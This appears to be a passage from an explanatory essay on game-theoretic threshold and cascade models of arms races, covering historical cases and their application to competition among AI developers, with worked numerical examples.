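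The word "multiplier" refers to the way each increase in expected building produces a larger one. In the invented example, raising p by one percentage point raises the cost limit by 0.0095, and 1.19 percent of possible rivals have costs within an interval of that width. Each additional point of expected building therefore produces another 1.19 points, and this continues until everyone builds. Baliga and Sjöström's second theorem shows that cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody, can sometimes avert the race even when the multiplier condition holds.

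### Distributions that let the chain stop

A distribution is concave if possible rivals with higher costs are no more common than those with lower costs. The uniform distribution in the example is the borderline case, since all costs are equally likely. Every concave distribution satisfies the multiplier condition. Its F is never below the uniform distribution's straight line, which is steep enough to satisfy the condition because the top cost is below d.

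In a convex distribution, low costs are relatively rare. A player with a fairly high cost may then hold back even though it expects everyone with a lower cost to build, because it is unlikely to meet one of them. This happens only if the distribution is convex enough. A mildly convex one with many possible rivals with costs near zero can still satisfy the condition.

Suppose F(c) = (c/0.8)², with d = 1 as before. This distribution violates the multiplier condition at every cost between 0 and 0.64. The end points in the table are also invented for illustration.

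| Distribution of costs | μ | Unconditional builders | Chance of building when the chain stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.05 | 6.25% | 100% |
| Convex | 0.05 | 0.39% | 0.46% |
| Convex | 0.20 | 6.25% | 25% |
| Convex | 0.21 | 6.9% | 100% |

Under the convex distribution with μ = 0.05, so few possible rivals have low costs that each additional point of expected building produces only about 0.15 points more, and the chain stops almost immediately. This is partly because the convex distribution starts with fewer unconditional builders than the uniform one. Raising μ to 0.20 gives it the same share of unconditional builders as the uniform one and makes every other player more willing to build, but the chain still stops at 25 percent.

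When μ rises further, from 0.20 to 0.21, expected building jumps from 25 percent to 100 percent. The convex distribution violates the multiplier condition in both cases, so a violation protects the players only if the gain from leading is small enough. The chain now needs 29 steps because each step adds very little when expected building is near 25 percent. In Granovetter's model, a slight change in the spread of thresholds caused a similar jump in crowd participation.

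Universal building is an equilibrium for every distribution in the table, even where restraint is also possible. A player that is certain its rival will build does better by building at any cost up to d, and all costs are below d. In the convex case with μ = 0.05, if both players start by putting the chance of the other building above about 60 percent, the same reasoning raises that chance until both are certain to build, while if they start below that level, it lowers the chance to 0.46 percent. A favorable distribution of costs therefore cannot prevent a race between players who already expect one.

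### The same diagonal test, applied to expectations

This model and Granovetter's share the same arithmetic. A player's threshold t is p or lower exactly when its cost is at most μ + p(d − μ). The fraction of possible rivals with thresholds of p or lower is therefore

G(p) = F(μ + p(d − μ))

Each step of reasoning replaces p with G(p), just as each round of a riot replaces the share of people who have joined with a new one, so the diagonal test applies. In the uniform example, G(p) = 0.0625 + 1.1875p, a straight line that starts above the diagonal and moves further away from it. In the convex example with μ = 0.20, G(p) = (0.25 + p)², which touches the diagonal at 25 percent without crossing it. At μ = 0.21, the curve no longer touches the diagonal.

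The multiplier condition is a form of the diagonal test. If μ is zero, meaning there is nothing to gain from leading, then G(p) = F(pd). With c = pd, the requirement that G(p) ≥ p becomes F(c)d ≥ c, which is the multiplier condition. When it holds, G never falls below the diagonal even if μ is zero. Any positive μ then raises G above the diagonal, except where everyone is already building.

Letting the top cost exceed d, as Baliga and Sjöström do in *The Hobbesian Trap*, adds holdouts to the model. With uniformly distributed costs, the model then has a single equilibrium, in which some players build and others hold back. Their formula for this equilibrium implies that the chance of building is a/(a + b), where a is the share of unconditional builders and b is the share of holdouts. Setting d = 1 and μ = 0.05, as in the first example, gives the following results.

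| Top cost | Unconditional builders | Holdouts | Chance of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.05 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 50% |
| 1.10 | 4.5% | 9.1% | 33% |
| 1.20 | 4.2% | 16.7% | 20% |

Holdouts can halve the chance of building even when they make up less than 5 percent of possible rivals, because they start a chain of reassurance. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) describes how the possibility of meeting a holdout leads players who are nearly holdouts to hold back, which reassures players with slightly lower costs, and so on. The equilibrium is where this chain meets the one that starts from the unconditional builders. Greater fear of falling behind (a higher d) moves the meeting point. With a top cost of 1.20, raising d from 1 to 1.1 increases the chance of building from 20 to 33 percent.

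The 2009 paper also gives a general condition under which the two chains leave only one equilibrium. When the players' costs are independent, it is enough for them to be so spread out that G is flatter than the diagonal everywhere, because G can then cross the diagonal only once. The paper also allows one player to have a publicly known tendency toward hostility. With uniform costs and a mix of builders and holdouts, the player facing the more hostile rival has more to fear, so it builds at some costs where that rival would hold back.

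Morris and Shin show in *Heterogeneity and Uniqueness in Interaction Games* that games with hidden information, games between neighbors and games between randomly matched members of a population all belong to one class, which gives a more general reason why the two models resemble each other. A player facing one rival of unknown cost is in much the same position as one about to meet a random member of a large population.

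However, the two models can make opposite predictions about the same participants. Suppose two governments both have a cost of 0.7 in the uniform example, and therefore a threshold of 0.68. If each could respond only to what it saw the other build, neither would start. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, both build at once because each fears the other may be an aggressor, though neither is. A cascade in expectations can therefore start from the possibility of an instigator, without the actual one that Granovetter's model requires. When the multiplier condition holds, every pair races, regardless of which players it contains.

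Granovetter's process starts from zero, but expectations have no natural starting point. Two governments with a long history of suspicion may start with expectations above an unstable crossing and settle at a much higher level of building than they would have reached from zero.

Baliga and Sjöström proved their result for two players. It should extend to more players if the loss from holding back and the gain from building vary with the share of rivals that build, in the simple proportional way described earlier, because only the expected share would then matter. The result also requires both players to agree on F, reason to the end of the chain, and expect their rival to do the same. In the uniform example, a government that stopped after the third step would put the chance of its rival building at 22 percent and would hold back if its own cost were above 0.26. If many governments stop that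 early, the model exaggerates the danger. Nobody can observe F directly, and some distributions imply universal building while others allow restraint, so the outcome of a single arms race cannot show whether this mechanism was at work.

### What the players know about each other

Making one player's cost public can stop the cascade. In the uniform example, suppose everyone learns player 2's cost while player 1's stays hidden. Baliga and Sjöström show that there is an equilibrium in which player 2 doesn't build if its cost is at least 0.109. When player 2 doesn't build, player 1 builds only if it is an unconditional builder. In this equilibrium, neither player builds in about 81 percent of cases, compared with none when both costs are hidden.

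This happens because player 1 has no reason to fear player 2, knowing that it is not an unconditional builder. Player 2 still faces a 6 percent chance that player 1 is an aggressor, but it no longer has to worry about player 1 building out of fear. Openness by one side could therefore prevent a race, although both may still build if each expects the other to. Such openness is difficult because c includes a leader's private priorities, which no inspector can measure.

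A cascade also requires the hidden costs to be widely spread. Suppose that each government gives its rival a 2 percent chance of being an unconditional builder and is otherwise sure that the rival's cost is between 0.35 and 0.45. With d = 1 and μ = 0.05, the fear of unconditional builders raises the cost limit from 0.05 to 0.069. No possible rival has a cost between 0.05 and 0.069, so the chain stops at 2 percent. Baliga and Sjöström show more generally that the multiplier condition fails when both costs are almost certain to be close to a known value. The players must be unsure both whether the rival is an aggressor and how reluctant it would be to build if it isn't one.

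Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, divides states into only two types, greedy states and security seekers. Baliga and Sjöström point out that security seekers in such a model have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. If every security seeker in the example above had a cost of 0.4, its threshold would be 0.37. A 5 or 10 percent chance of a greedy rival would not lead it to arm, and there would be no states with intermediate costs to arm first and give it more reason to fear.

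In Kydd's model, by contrast, each state receives private intelligence about the other, so some security seekers are more fearful than others, and a visible buildup gives a rival rational grounds for more fear. Weak states and those for which a race would be especially costly are the most likely to signal peaceful intentions by not building. Governments probably differ by degree, as Baliga and Sjöström assume, rather than falling neatly into Kydd's two types. But a range of costs can support a long chain only if enough possible rivals have low costs, and neither paper establishes that they do.

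Independent costs are a reasonable assumption when the uncertainty is about leaders' attitudes, but a less plausible one when both sides are trying to judge the same thing, such as the value of a disputed oil field, because each player can then infer something about its rival's estimate from its own. In a global game, each player gets a slightly inaccurate reading of payoffs that depend on a shared state of the world. In the version Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993, the outcome becomes unique as the errors shrink, even though the players are then nearly certain of each other's payoffs.

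That outcome need not be a race. The players choose whichever joint action is "risk dominant", which for two players with the same cost means the better choice against a rival that is equally likely to build or not. With Baliga and Sjöström's payoffs, joint building is risk dominant only if the two costs add up to less than d + μ. With d = 1 and μ = 0.05, two players with costs of 0.4 would build and two with costs of 0.6 would hold back. If costs were instead independent and uniformly distributed up to 0.8, both pairs would build.

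According to Baliga and Sjöström, Morris and Shin show that either enough uncertainty or enough correlation can produce a unique outcome. Between these two cases, the effect of correlation is ambiguous. It makes a fairly hostile player more afraid, because that player thinks its rival is probably hostile too, but it gives a peaceful player more reason to expect a peaceful rival. Baliga and Sjöström prefer models with large uncertainty because they doubt that leaders can be nearly sure of an enemy's payoffs.

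Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reach a bleaker result with a model in which two countries are both unsure whether military technology favors offense or defense. They face a prisoner's dilemma if it favors offense and a stag hunt if it favors defense. In the simplest cases, each country estimates the balance with at most a small error and cooperates only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to cooperate.

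Suppose there were a lowest reading at which either country would cooperate. A country with that reading would know that its rival's reading was as likely to be lower as higher. Since no country cooperates at a lower reading, it could be at most 50 percent confident that its rival would cooperate, which is not enough. It would therefore defect, so no such lowest reading can exist, and both countries always defect. This is true even if each is certain that they are in a stag hunt and certain that the other is certain too, because doubts remain further along the chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs. Acharya and Ramsay treat this chain as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions. Their result also depends on the assumption that cooperation is the riskier choice even when defense has a large advantage, which makes it much easier for fear to prevent cooperation.

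States that face each other repeatedly have another reason not to arm. Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, repeats Baliga and Sjöström's game indefinitely, so a state that builds risks provoking a rival that had no plans to build. This fear of setting off a race can restrain even a state that would like to be the only one armed. Balsgaard offers it as one explanation of why so few countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Second World War, although in other models the explanation is the threat of preventive war by existing nuclear powers.

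Repetition also changes the effect of holdouts. More holdouts mean less building in the single game, but in Balsgaard's repeated game a larger share of them makes peaceful cooperation less likely, because an aggressive state has little reason to fear retaliation from a rival that will never build.

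## When a rival's buildup deters, and what past arms races show

A cascade can spread only if one participant's buildup makes others more willing to build, but in some conflicts it makes them less willing. If two countries claim the same empty territory and one of them sends soldiers, the other may well prefer to give up its claim rather than risk a war. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

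In the payoff table used so far, chicken arises when μ is larger than d and both participants' costs lie between the two. Leading is worth more than falling behind costs, so actions are strategic substitutes. A participant still builds if c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd, but the right-hand side now falls as p rises. Solving for p gives

p ≤ (μ − c)/(μ − d)

The participant therefore builds when p is below a ceiling, rather than above a threshold as before. With d = 2, μ = 10 and c = 6, the ceiling is 0.5. The participant builds at p = 0.4, where building is worth 0 and holding back is worth −0.8, but holds back at p = 0.6, where building is worth −2 and holding back is worth −1.2.

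### Why backing down does not spread a buildup

Fear of a hidden aggressor also matters in chicken, but there it leads some players to back down and others to build. In Baliga and Sjöström's *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, a player that is almost a holdout backs down because its rival might be an unconditional builder. Knowing this, a rival that is almost an unconditional builder becomes confident enough to build, which leads players slightly bolder than the first to back down too, and so on.

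Suppose that d = 2, μ = 10 and costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 12. Unconditional builders, now those with costs below d, make up 17 percent of possible rivals. If players expected only those rivals to build, 72 percent would want to build. If they expected 72 percent to build, only 35 percent would want to. The estimates swing back and forth and settle at 50 percent.

On the diagonal graph, G now slopes downward, with a slope of −2/3, so it can cross the diagonal only once and there is no tipping point. In a large population with these costs, an accident that led an extra 4 percent to build would raise the total by only 2.4 percent, because others would drop out in response. With the earlier slope of 0.5, the same accident added 8 percent.

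The two games also differ in how one side's reluctance affects the other. The next table compares them using the same invented costs. In the second row, everyone knows that player 1's costs are 2 higher than player 2's.

| Range of costs | Stag hunt payoffs (d = 10, μ = 2) | Chicken payoffs (d = 2, μ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Both players: 0 to 12 | Each builds with probability 50% | Each builds with probability 50% |
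| Player 1: 2 to 14; player 2: 0 to 12 | Player 1: 20%; player 2: 30% | Player 1: 20%; player 2: 70% |

In the stag hunt, player 1's known reluctance to build reassures player 2, and both build less, but in chicken it emboldens player 2. Baliga and Sjöström prove more generally that in chicken the less hostile player is intimidated and the more hostile one becomes more aggressive. A reputation for hostility is therefore useful in chicken, while in a stag hunt it mostly frightens the other side into building.

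### First-mover advantage and the cost of conflict

Whether a conflict is a stag hunt or chicken depends partly on technology. In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, a conflict is chicken-like if a clash between two aggressive players is worse for each of them than being caught unprepared by an aggressive rival. Greater losses from fighting therefore favor backing down, while greater losses from being caught unprepared favor escalation.

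Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, derive the payoffs from a dispute over territory. Each of two players can leave the existing division alone or commit to taking a larger share. If both make this challenge, they fight. If only one does, the other can concede or fight. The challenger may have a first-mover advantage, which raises its chance of winning a fight. A challenger demands the most that its rival would concede without fighting.

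For two equally matched players, the game has strategic complements if the players lose little from conflict itself and the first-mover advantage is large. Otherwise it has strategic substitutes. A first-mover advantage makes it worse to be caught holding back, but also more rewarding to challenge a rival that holds back. The first effect is stronger as long as losing a piece of one's own territory hurts more than gaining an equal piece helps. If the players regard the territory as indivisible, perhaps because of national prestige, the first effect is no longer stronger and the game is always chicken.

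Suppose that the value of territory rises with the square root of the share held, and that a conflict does each side damage equal to a tenth of the whole territory's value. Baliga and Sjöström's equations then give strategic complements only if moving first raises the chance of winning from 50 percent to at least about 79 percent. If the damage is more than about a fifth of the territory's value, no first-mover advantage is large enough to produce them.

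A larger first-mover advantage always makes conflict more likely in this model, because the challenger can extract more. Raising the cost of conflict from a low level also makes conflict more likely, because each side expects the other to concede more to avoid a fight. Once the cost is high enough that a second mover would concede everything, there is nothing more to extract, and any further rise makes both sides more cautious. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that this may be why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars. They cite Khrushchev's support for the Cuban revolution, which he apparently thought the United States would accept rather than risk a major war.

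These results concern challenges that the other side can still answer by conceding. Baliga and Sjöström note that if the players instead feared surprise attacks that led automatically to war, a high cost of conflict combined with a large first-mover advantage could make their actions strategic complements. The model also mostly covers a single encounter. In a two-period example, each player would challenge with probability 20 percent if the game were played once, but neither challenges in the first period when there will be a second, because a rival that has lost territory will fight harder to get it back.

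### When weapons make peace safer

Weapons can also deter without anyone backing down, by making an attack too damaging for both sides. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) study two groups that decide in every period whether to stay peaceful or attack. The paper distinguishes the predatory temptation to attack a peaceful rival from the preemptive temptation to attack because the rival is about to.

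If both groups know all the payoffs, peace can last as long as permanent peace is worth at least as much as a surprise attack. More weapons on both sides make war more destructive, so they always help. But suppose that the groups are in a global game, each with its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the benefits of peace. For equally armed groups, peace now requires that

value of peace − payoff from attacking first > payoff if both attack − payoff from being attacked

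The right-hand side is the preemptive incentive. It matters however small the errors are, because each group fears that the other has read the situation differently. The next table gives invented payoffs for three levels of armament, with permanent peace worth 10.

| Weapons on both sides | Attack first | Both attack | Be attacked | Left side | Right side | Can peace last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
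| Few | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Intermediate | 7 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 4 | No |
| Very destructive | −20 | −20.5 | −21 | 30 | 0.5 | Yes |

Weapons of intermediate destructiveness make attacking less profitable, but they do the most damage to a group caught by surprise, so the fear of being attacked rises more than the temptation to attack falls. With the most destructive weapons, it hardly matters who strikes first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel use this difference to reconcile two common views, that nuclear weapons helped prevent direct war between the superpowers and that semi-automatic weapons have fueled civil wars in Africa. Additional weapons tend to be destabilizing when striking first gives a large advantage, although this depends on how quickly destruction grows with the size of the arsenal.

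Unequal strength can also help keep the peace. A much stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker one gains little by launching one. The weaker group still needs enough weapons to make attacking it unprofitable. However, the model takes the stocks of weapons as given, so it can show that a completed buildup would be stabilizing, but not whether the participants would get through the intermediate stage safely or why they would build at all.

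### How a third party can set off a spiral

A third party that gains from hostility between two countries can sometimes cause it just by speaking. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, add such a provocateur to their game. The provocateur knows player A's cost and wants A to build and player B to hold back. It can only send a public message, and both players know what it wants.

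The provocateur sends a message only when A is an intermediate type, which would hold back if left alone but would build if B seemed likely to. If A is certain to build or certain to hold back, a provocation can only make B more hostile, so the provocateur stays quiet. B therefore learns from a provocation that A is about to build, and builds unless it is a holdout. This justifies A's fear that B will build, so A builds as well.

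B also becomes more likely to build when a provocateur stays silent. The provocateur would have spoken if A were an intermediate type, so B can rule out some of the types that would have held back and becomes more suspicious. With the invented stag hunt payoffs above and costs between 0 and 12, each player has a 50 percent chance of building if there is no provocateur. With one, B's chance of building is 83 percent after a provocation and 62 percent after silence, and the chance that both build rises from 25 to 48 percent.

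Both players would be better off ignoring the provocateur, and there is an equilibrium in which they do. But a leader who doesn't respond may look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström show that if the political reward for a tough response is large enough, and some conditions on the distribution of costs hold, ignoring the provocation is no longer an equilibrium. Their main example is the December 2001 attack on the Indian parliament by militants they describe as sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilized, and Pakistan's president moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border.

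In a game of chicken, the same provocateur has no influence, because any message that made B more likely to build would make A more likely to back down, which is the opposite of what the provocateur wants. A pacifist who mainly wants to restrain A can have influence, for example by organizing a peace rally that shows A will back down. But the rally also makes B more aggressive, so it does not necessarily make peace more likely.

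Governments may not know whether a rival will respond to toughness by backing down or by becoming more aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström find that the provocation still works if the chance that B will back down is small, but fails if it is large. They point out that Americans disagreed throughout the Cold War about which response to expect from the Soviet Union. The same disagreement affects how people interpret older cases. Political scientists often treat the First World War as an unwanted spiral and the Second as a failure to deter Hitler.

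### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany began to build a large battle fleet under naval laws passed in 1898 and 1900. Admiral Tirpitz, who planned it, expected that a fleet that could seriously damage the Royal Navy would make Britain unwilling to risk war and more willing to make concessions. In effect, he was counting on a game of chicken. Britain built more ships instead. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made earlier battleships obsolete. In 1909, when British officials feared that Germany was secretly speeding up construction, the government approved eight new battleships after first planning four. This buildup was preemptive, and Germany turned out to have built fewer ships than officials had feared.

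In March 1912, Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, proposed a "naval holiday". If Germany gave up the three battleships it was expected to begin in 1913, Britain would give up the five it would otherwise have built. He repeated the offer in 1913, but Germany did not accept.

A threshold model would predict that Britain and Germany would accept the naval holiday if they were in a stag hunt and trusted each other. Germany's refusal might mean that it was an unconditional builder. But a pause would also have preserved Britain's lead, so a German government with purely defensive aims had a reason to refuse. By then Germany was giving priority to its army because of the threat from France and Russia, and the naval race slowed without an agreement. British shipbuilding may have deterred Germany, but the cost of the fleet and domestic resistance to the taxes needed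 to pay for it could also explain the slowdown.

The race between Britain and Germany is a poor test of a cascade because it had only two main participants and each chose how many ships to build. The sequence in South America was clearer. Brazil ordered dreadnoughts in 1907, and Argentina and then Chile ordered their own over the next few years. A threshold model would predict this sequence if Argentina's threshold was low and Chile's somewhat higher, but national prestige and easy access to foreign shipyards could also explain it.

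### The mobilizations of 1914

The First World War began with what looks very much like a cascade. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28, 1914. Russia ordered general mobilization on July 30, Germany and France followed on August 1, and Britain entered the war on August 4 after Germany invaded Belgium. A threshold model predicts a sequence like this if each country's move was enough to bring in the next.

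Historians disagree about whether fear drove the powers to war in 1914. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström quote Iklé's view that each power rushed to mobilize and attack mainly because it feared that waiting would let the enemy strike a decisive blow first. They also cite Fischer, who argued that Germany aggressively sought to expand its territory and commerce. If Fischer was right, Germany may have been closer to an unconditional builder than to a country that armed out of fear.

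Alliances and commitments predict much the same order without thresholds. Russia backed Serbia, Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary, France was allied with Russia, and Britain had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. They explain Italy's behavior less well. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed neutral in 1914, on the grounds that its alliance was defensive, and joined the other side in 1915. The threshold model could account for this just by giving Italy a higher threshold.

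The case does support the theory's claim that beliefs about first-mover advantage matter more than the facts. Baliga and Sjöström note that trench warfare had made defense dominant by the First World War, but people in Germany and Britain still believed offense was dominant. A government that expects the first blow to be decisive has a lower threshold for mobilizing, even if it is wrong.

In 1995, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three preemptive wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He thought the political damage from striking first helped explain why there were so few. Their rarity is good evidence that mutual fear of attack does not regularly lead to war. It is much weaker evidence about preemptive buildups, because a government that orders more weapons does not have to take the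 blame for starting a war.

### Nuclear dominoes

In March 1963, President Kennedy said he feared that the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain and France. South Africa built a few weapons and later dismantled them.

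Part of this history fits a cascade. The Soviet Union followed the United States, India's program gained support after China's first test in 1964, and Pakistan followed India. A model in which every state counted all nuclear powers equally would predict growing pressure on everyone else, which did not happen. If states respond mainly to their own rivals, the chain should stop once it reaches states without a nuclear-armed enemy. But this does not explain why West Germany, Japan and South Korea did not build nuclear weapons, since each faced such an enemy.

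American protection is a plausible reason for restraint in all three cases. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to give up their weapons programs in the 1970s, and most states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Nuclear weapons are also expensive, and some governments gained more at home from trade and foreign investment than they would have from a bomb. Fear of nuclear retaliation may have discouraged some states from building weapons, but it could equally have given unprotected states a reason to build them.

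The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that his colleagues had been too quick to dismiss the domino theory. In his account, China's test pushed other countries toward nuclear weapons, and American efforts to stop them were an important reason few succeeded. Kennedy's forecast may therefore have been wrong partly because governments took it seriously. The small number of nuclear states is thus weak evidence that countries' thresholds were high to begin with. A security guarantee reduces d, the loss from holding back, and the threat of sanctions raises c, so both would have raised thresholds after 1963.

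### Thresholds inferred after the event

A modeler can make a threshold model fit every one of these cases by choosing the thresholds after the fact. The threshold for each country that built is set at the share of its rivals that had already built when it joined the race, and the threshold for each country that never built is set above the highest share it faced. The model then reproduces the history perfectly, but it would fit a random order of joining just as well.

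Thresholds and games chosen after the fact can explain any outcome. If a country builds earlier than expected, one can say its threshold was low, and if it drops out, that its threshold rose. If restraint follows a rival's buildup, one can say the game was chicken. Such explanations give no reason to favor fear over alliances, cost or domestic politics as the cause, and they don't help predict who will join next.

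A real test needs a prediction that could prove wrong and evidence about thresholds from before the choice, such as internal documents in which officials say what they would do if a rival built. Public commitments can sometimes provide this evidence too. In the speech proposing the naval holiday, Churchill also announced that Britain would build two battleships for every one that Germany added to its existing program. He said this before the German parliament had voted on any more ships, so anyone could compare Britain's later orders with the rule.

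## How differing risk tolerances become thresholds for AI developers

An AI developer that fears a disaster more than its rivals do will usually wait until more of them are racing, meaning developing at full speed, before it races too. How long it waits also depends on what else it fears. In the formula t = (c − μ)/(d − μ), a developer's view of the danger enters through its cost:

c = spending + (added risk of disaster × loss in a disaster)

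The added risk is how much the developer thinks its own racing raises the chance of a disaster, not the overall chance of one. As before, d is its loss from being left behind and μ is its gain from a lead. The numbers in the examples below are hypothetical.

Suppose a developer would spend 1 on racing, would lose 100 in a disaster, and thinks racing would raise the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points. Its cost of racing is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6. With d = 10 and μ = 2, its threshold is 0.5. Each of the developer's judgments is changed separately in the table.

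| What changes | c | d | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 10 | 0.5 |
| It would lose 40 in a disaster, not 100 | 3 | 10 | 0.125 |
| It thinks racing adds 2 points of risk, not 5 | 3 | 10 | 0.125 |
| It would lose 15 from being left behind, not 10 | 6 | 15 | 0.31 |

A developer that tolerates risk because it would lose less in a disaster can have the same threshold as one that is optimistic about safety. Granovetter similarly noted that rioters with the same threshold can have different politics. New evidence would change the two developers' thresholds by different amounts. If a failed safety test convinced both that racing adds 6 points of risk, the optimist's threshold would rise to 0.625, while the risk-tolerant developer's would rise only to 0.175.

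Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that the reason for a developer's caution can also matter for policy. In their model, developers divide computing power between safety and performance, and a third party can make computing cheaper for one of them. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning. Suppose one of two developers is cautious because it thinks safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two developers' beliefs differ enough, helping the cautious one is safer than helping its rival. But if it is cautious because a disaster would hurt it more, helping the less cautious rival is often safer. The help relieves some of the rival's pressure to skimp on safety, and the cautious developer won't skimp much even when it is behind. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically at selected values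 but did not prove them.

Distrust of what a rival would do with a lead raises d. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman measure this distrust as "enmity" in a race model that Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate and extend in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. An enmity of 0.4 means that a rival's win is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. If a disaster would be a loss of 100 for the developer and holding back raises the chance of a rival's win by 25 percentage points, then d = 0.25 × 0.4 × 100 = 10. An enmity of 0.6 gives the 15 in the table's last row. At 0.2, d is 5, less than the developer's cost of 6, so the developer becomes a holdout.

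Distrust of a rival's word raises p instead of changing the threshold. A developer with five rivals and a threshold of 0.5 will race if it believes three of them are secretly racing, even if none of them is.

A general dislike of risk has no fixed effect on the threshold. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that risk-averse developers may speed up because they see falling behind as a certain, immediate loss and disaster as only a future possibility. If the developer in the table cared 1.5 times as much about both losses, its cost would be 8.5 and its d would be 15, but its threshold would still be 0.5. Knowing that a developer is risk-averse therefore does little to predict when it will race unless one also knows which risk it is averse to.

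### A race among six developers

The next example has six developers, all with d = 10 and μ = 2. A developer races if c is at most 2 + 8p, where p is the share of its five rivals that are racing. The rule again assumes that losses and gains vary in proportion to that share.

| Developer | Cost | Threshold | Rivals that must race before it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | −0.06 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 1 |
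| C | 5 | 0.375 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| E | 8 | 0.75 | 4 |
| F | 12 | 1.25 | Never races |

Suppose nobody is racing at first. A starts because it is an unconditional builder. The others see one of their five rivals racing, which raises the highest acceptable cost to 3.6, and B joins. Two racers raise the limit to 5.2 and bring in C, three raise it to 6.8 and bring in D, and four raise it to 8.4 and bring in E. F then sees all five rivals racing, but it holds back because its cost is above the new limit of 10.

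All five racers end up worse off than if nobody had raced. A loses 1.1 and E loses 7.6. F, which did nothing to cause the race, loses the most, at 10. These figures leave out the danger each developer faces from its rivals' racing. Including it would increase everyone's losses but change no one's choice, because each developer faces that danger whether or not it races.

If B's cost is 4 instead of 3 and all developers start out restrained, only A races. The limit for everyone else is 3.6, which is below B's cost and the even higher costs of the remaining developers. If B spends 1 and would lose 100 in a disaster, its cost rises from 3 to 4 when it thinks its racing adds 3 percentage points of risk instead of 2. This change raises the group's average cost only from 5.9 to 6.1.

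*Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* emphasizes that a cascade has to pass through every intermediate stage, and with B at 4, no developer is willing to be the second to race. A forecaster who only counted the developers with thresholds of 0.8 or lower would miss this, finding five in both cases and expecting five racers each time.

### Why history matters

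If all five are already racing when B's cost rises to 4, they all keep racing. B, C, D and E each see four of their five rivals racing, so the limit is 8.4 and none of them has a reason to stop. The same six developers, with the same costs, can therefore end up with one racer or five, depending on whether B becomes more cautious before A starts or after all five have joined.

A short lapse can have the same lasting effect. Suppose B's cost is 4 and only A is racing. Then one other developer speeds up briefly, perhaps because of a false report about a rival. Two developers are now racing, which is enough for B and C to join, and D and E follow. This happens even if F is the developer that lapsed, and the other five keep racing after F resumes holding back. In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, random errors bridged gaps between thresholds in much the same way.

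Running the example backwards shows which developers the race depends on. The next table starts with five developers racing and B's cost at 3, and shows what happens when one of them is forced to stop permanently.

| Developer made to stop | Others that then stop, in order | Still racing |
|---|---|---|
| A | E, D, C, B | Nobody |
| B | E, D, C | A |
| C | E, D | A, B |
| D | E | A, B, C |
| E | Nobody | A, B, C, D |

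When A stops, each of the four remaining racers has three rivals instead of four. The limit falls to 6.8, which is too low for E, so E stops. That lowers the limit to 5.2 and D stops, which lowers it to 3.6 and C stops. B isn't willing to race alone, so it stops too. Stopping D instead of A has a much smaller effect, because A, B and C were willing to race before D joined.

If B's cost is 3, the stop has to last, because the whole race starts again as soon as A is free to resume. If B's cost is 4, a temporary stop by A, B or C is enough to leave only A racing afterwards, because the others won't start again after seeing just one rival race. A temporary stop by D or E would still have no lasting effect.

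### When only the leader creates the danger

The six costs are based on the assumption that each racer adds its own danger. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) supports this assumption by noting that if avoiding a disaster requires a certain level of care from every developer, having more developers makes it more likely that one of them fails, although the safety of different systems may be correlated. If five racers each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23 percent. The paper also warns that if cautious developers refuse to cut back on safety to keep up, the least cautious may end up with the most powerful systems.

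Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume instead that the danger depends only on how advanced the leading developer is. Their model has two identical firms, but the assumption would also change the example with six. Suppose all six start level, each spends 1 on racing, and the rest of each developer's cost is the danger it adds. Once A races, a developer that keeps level with A adds no further danger, so its cost of joining falls to 1. Everyone then joins, including F, whether B's cost was 3 or 4.

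Stopping A would no longer end the race. As long as at least two developers are racing, each can reason that the danger will exist whatever it does. Someone would have to stop five of the six developers before the last one's choice again determined the level of danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise finds that increasing a catastrophic risk that all players share equally can fail to stop a race.

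A developer well ahead of the others adds to the danger by continuing, so its threshold matters far more than its followers' thresholds. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a follower can race to catch up without adding to the danger while the leader waits.

### When the leader counts for more

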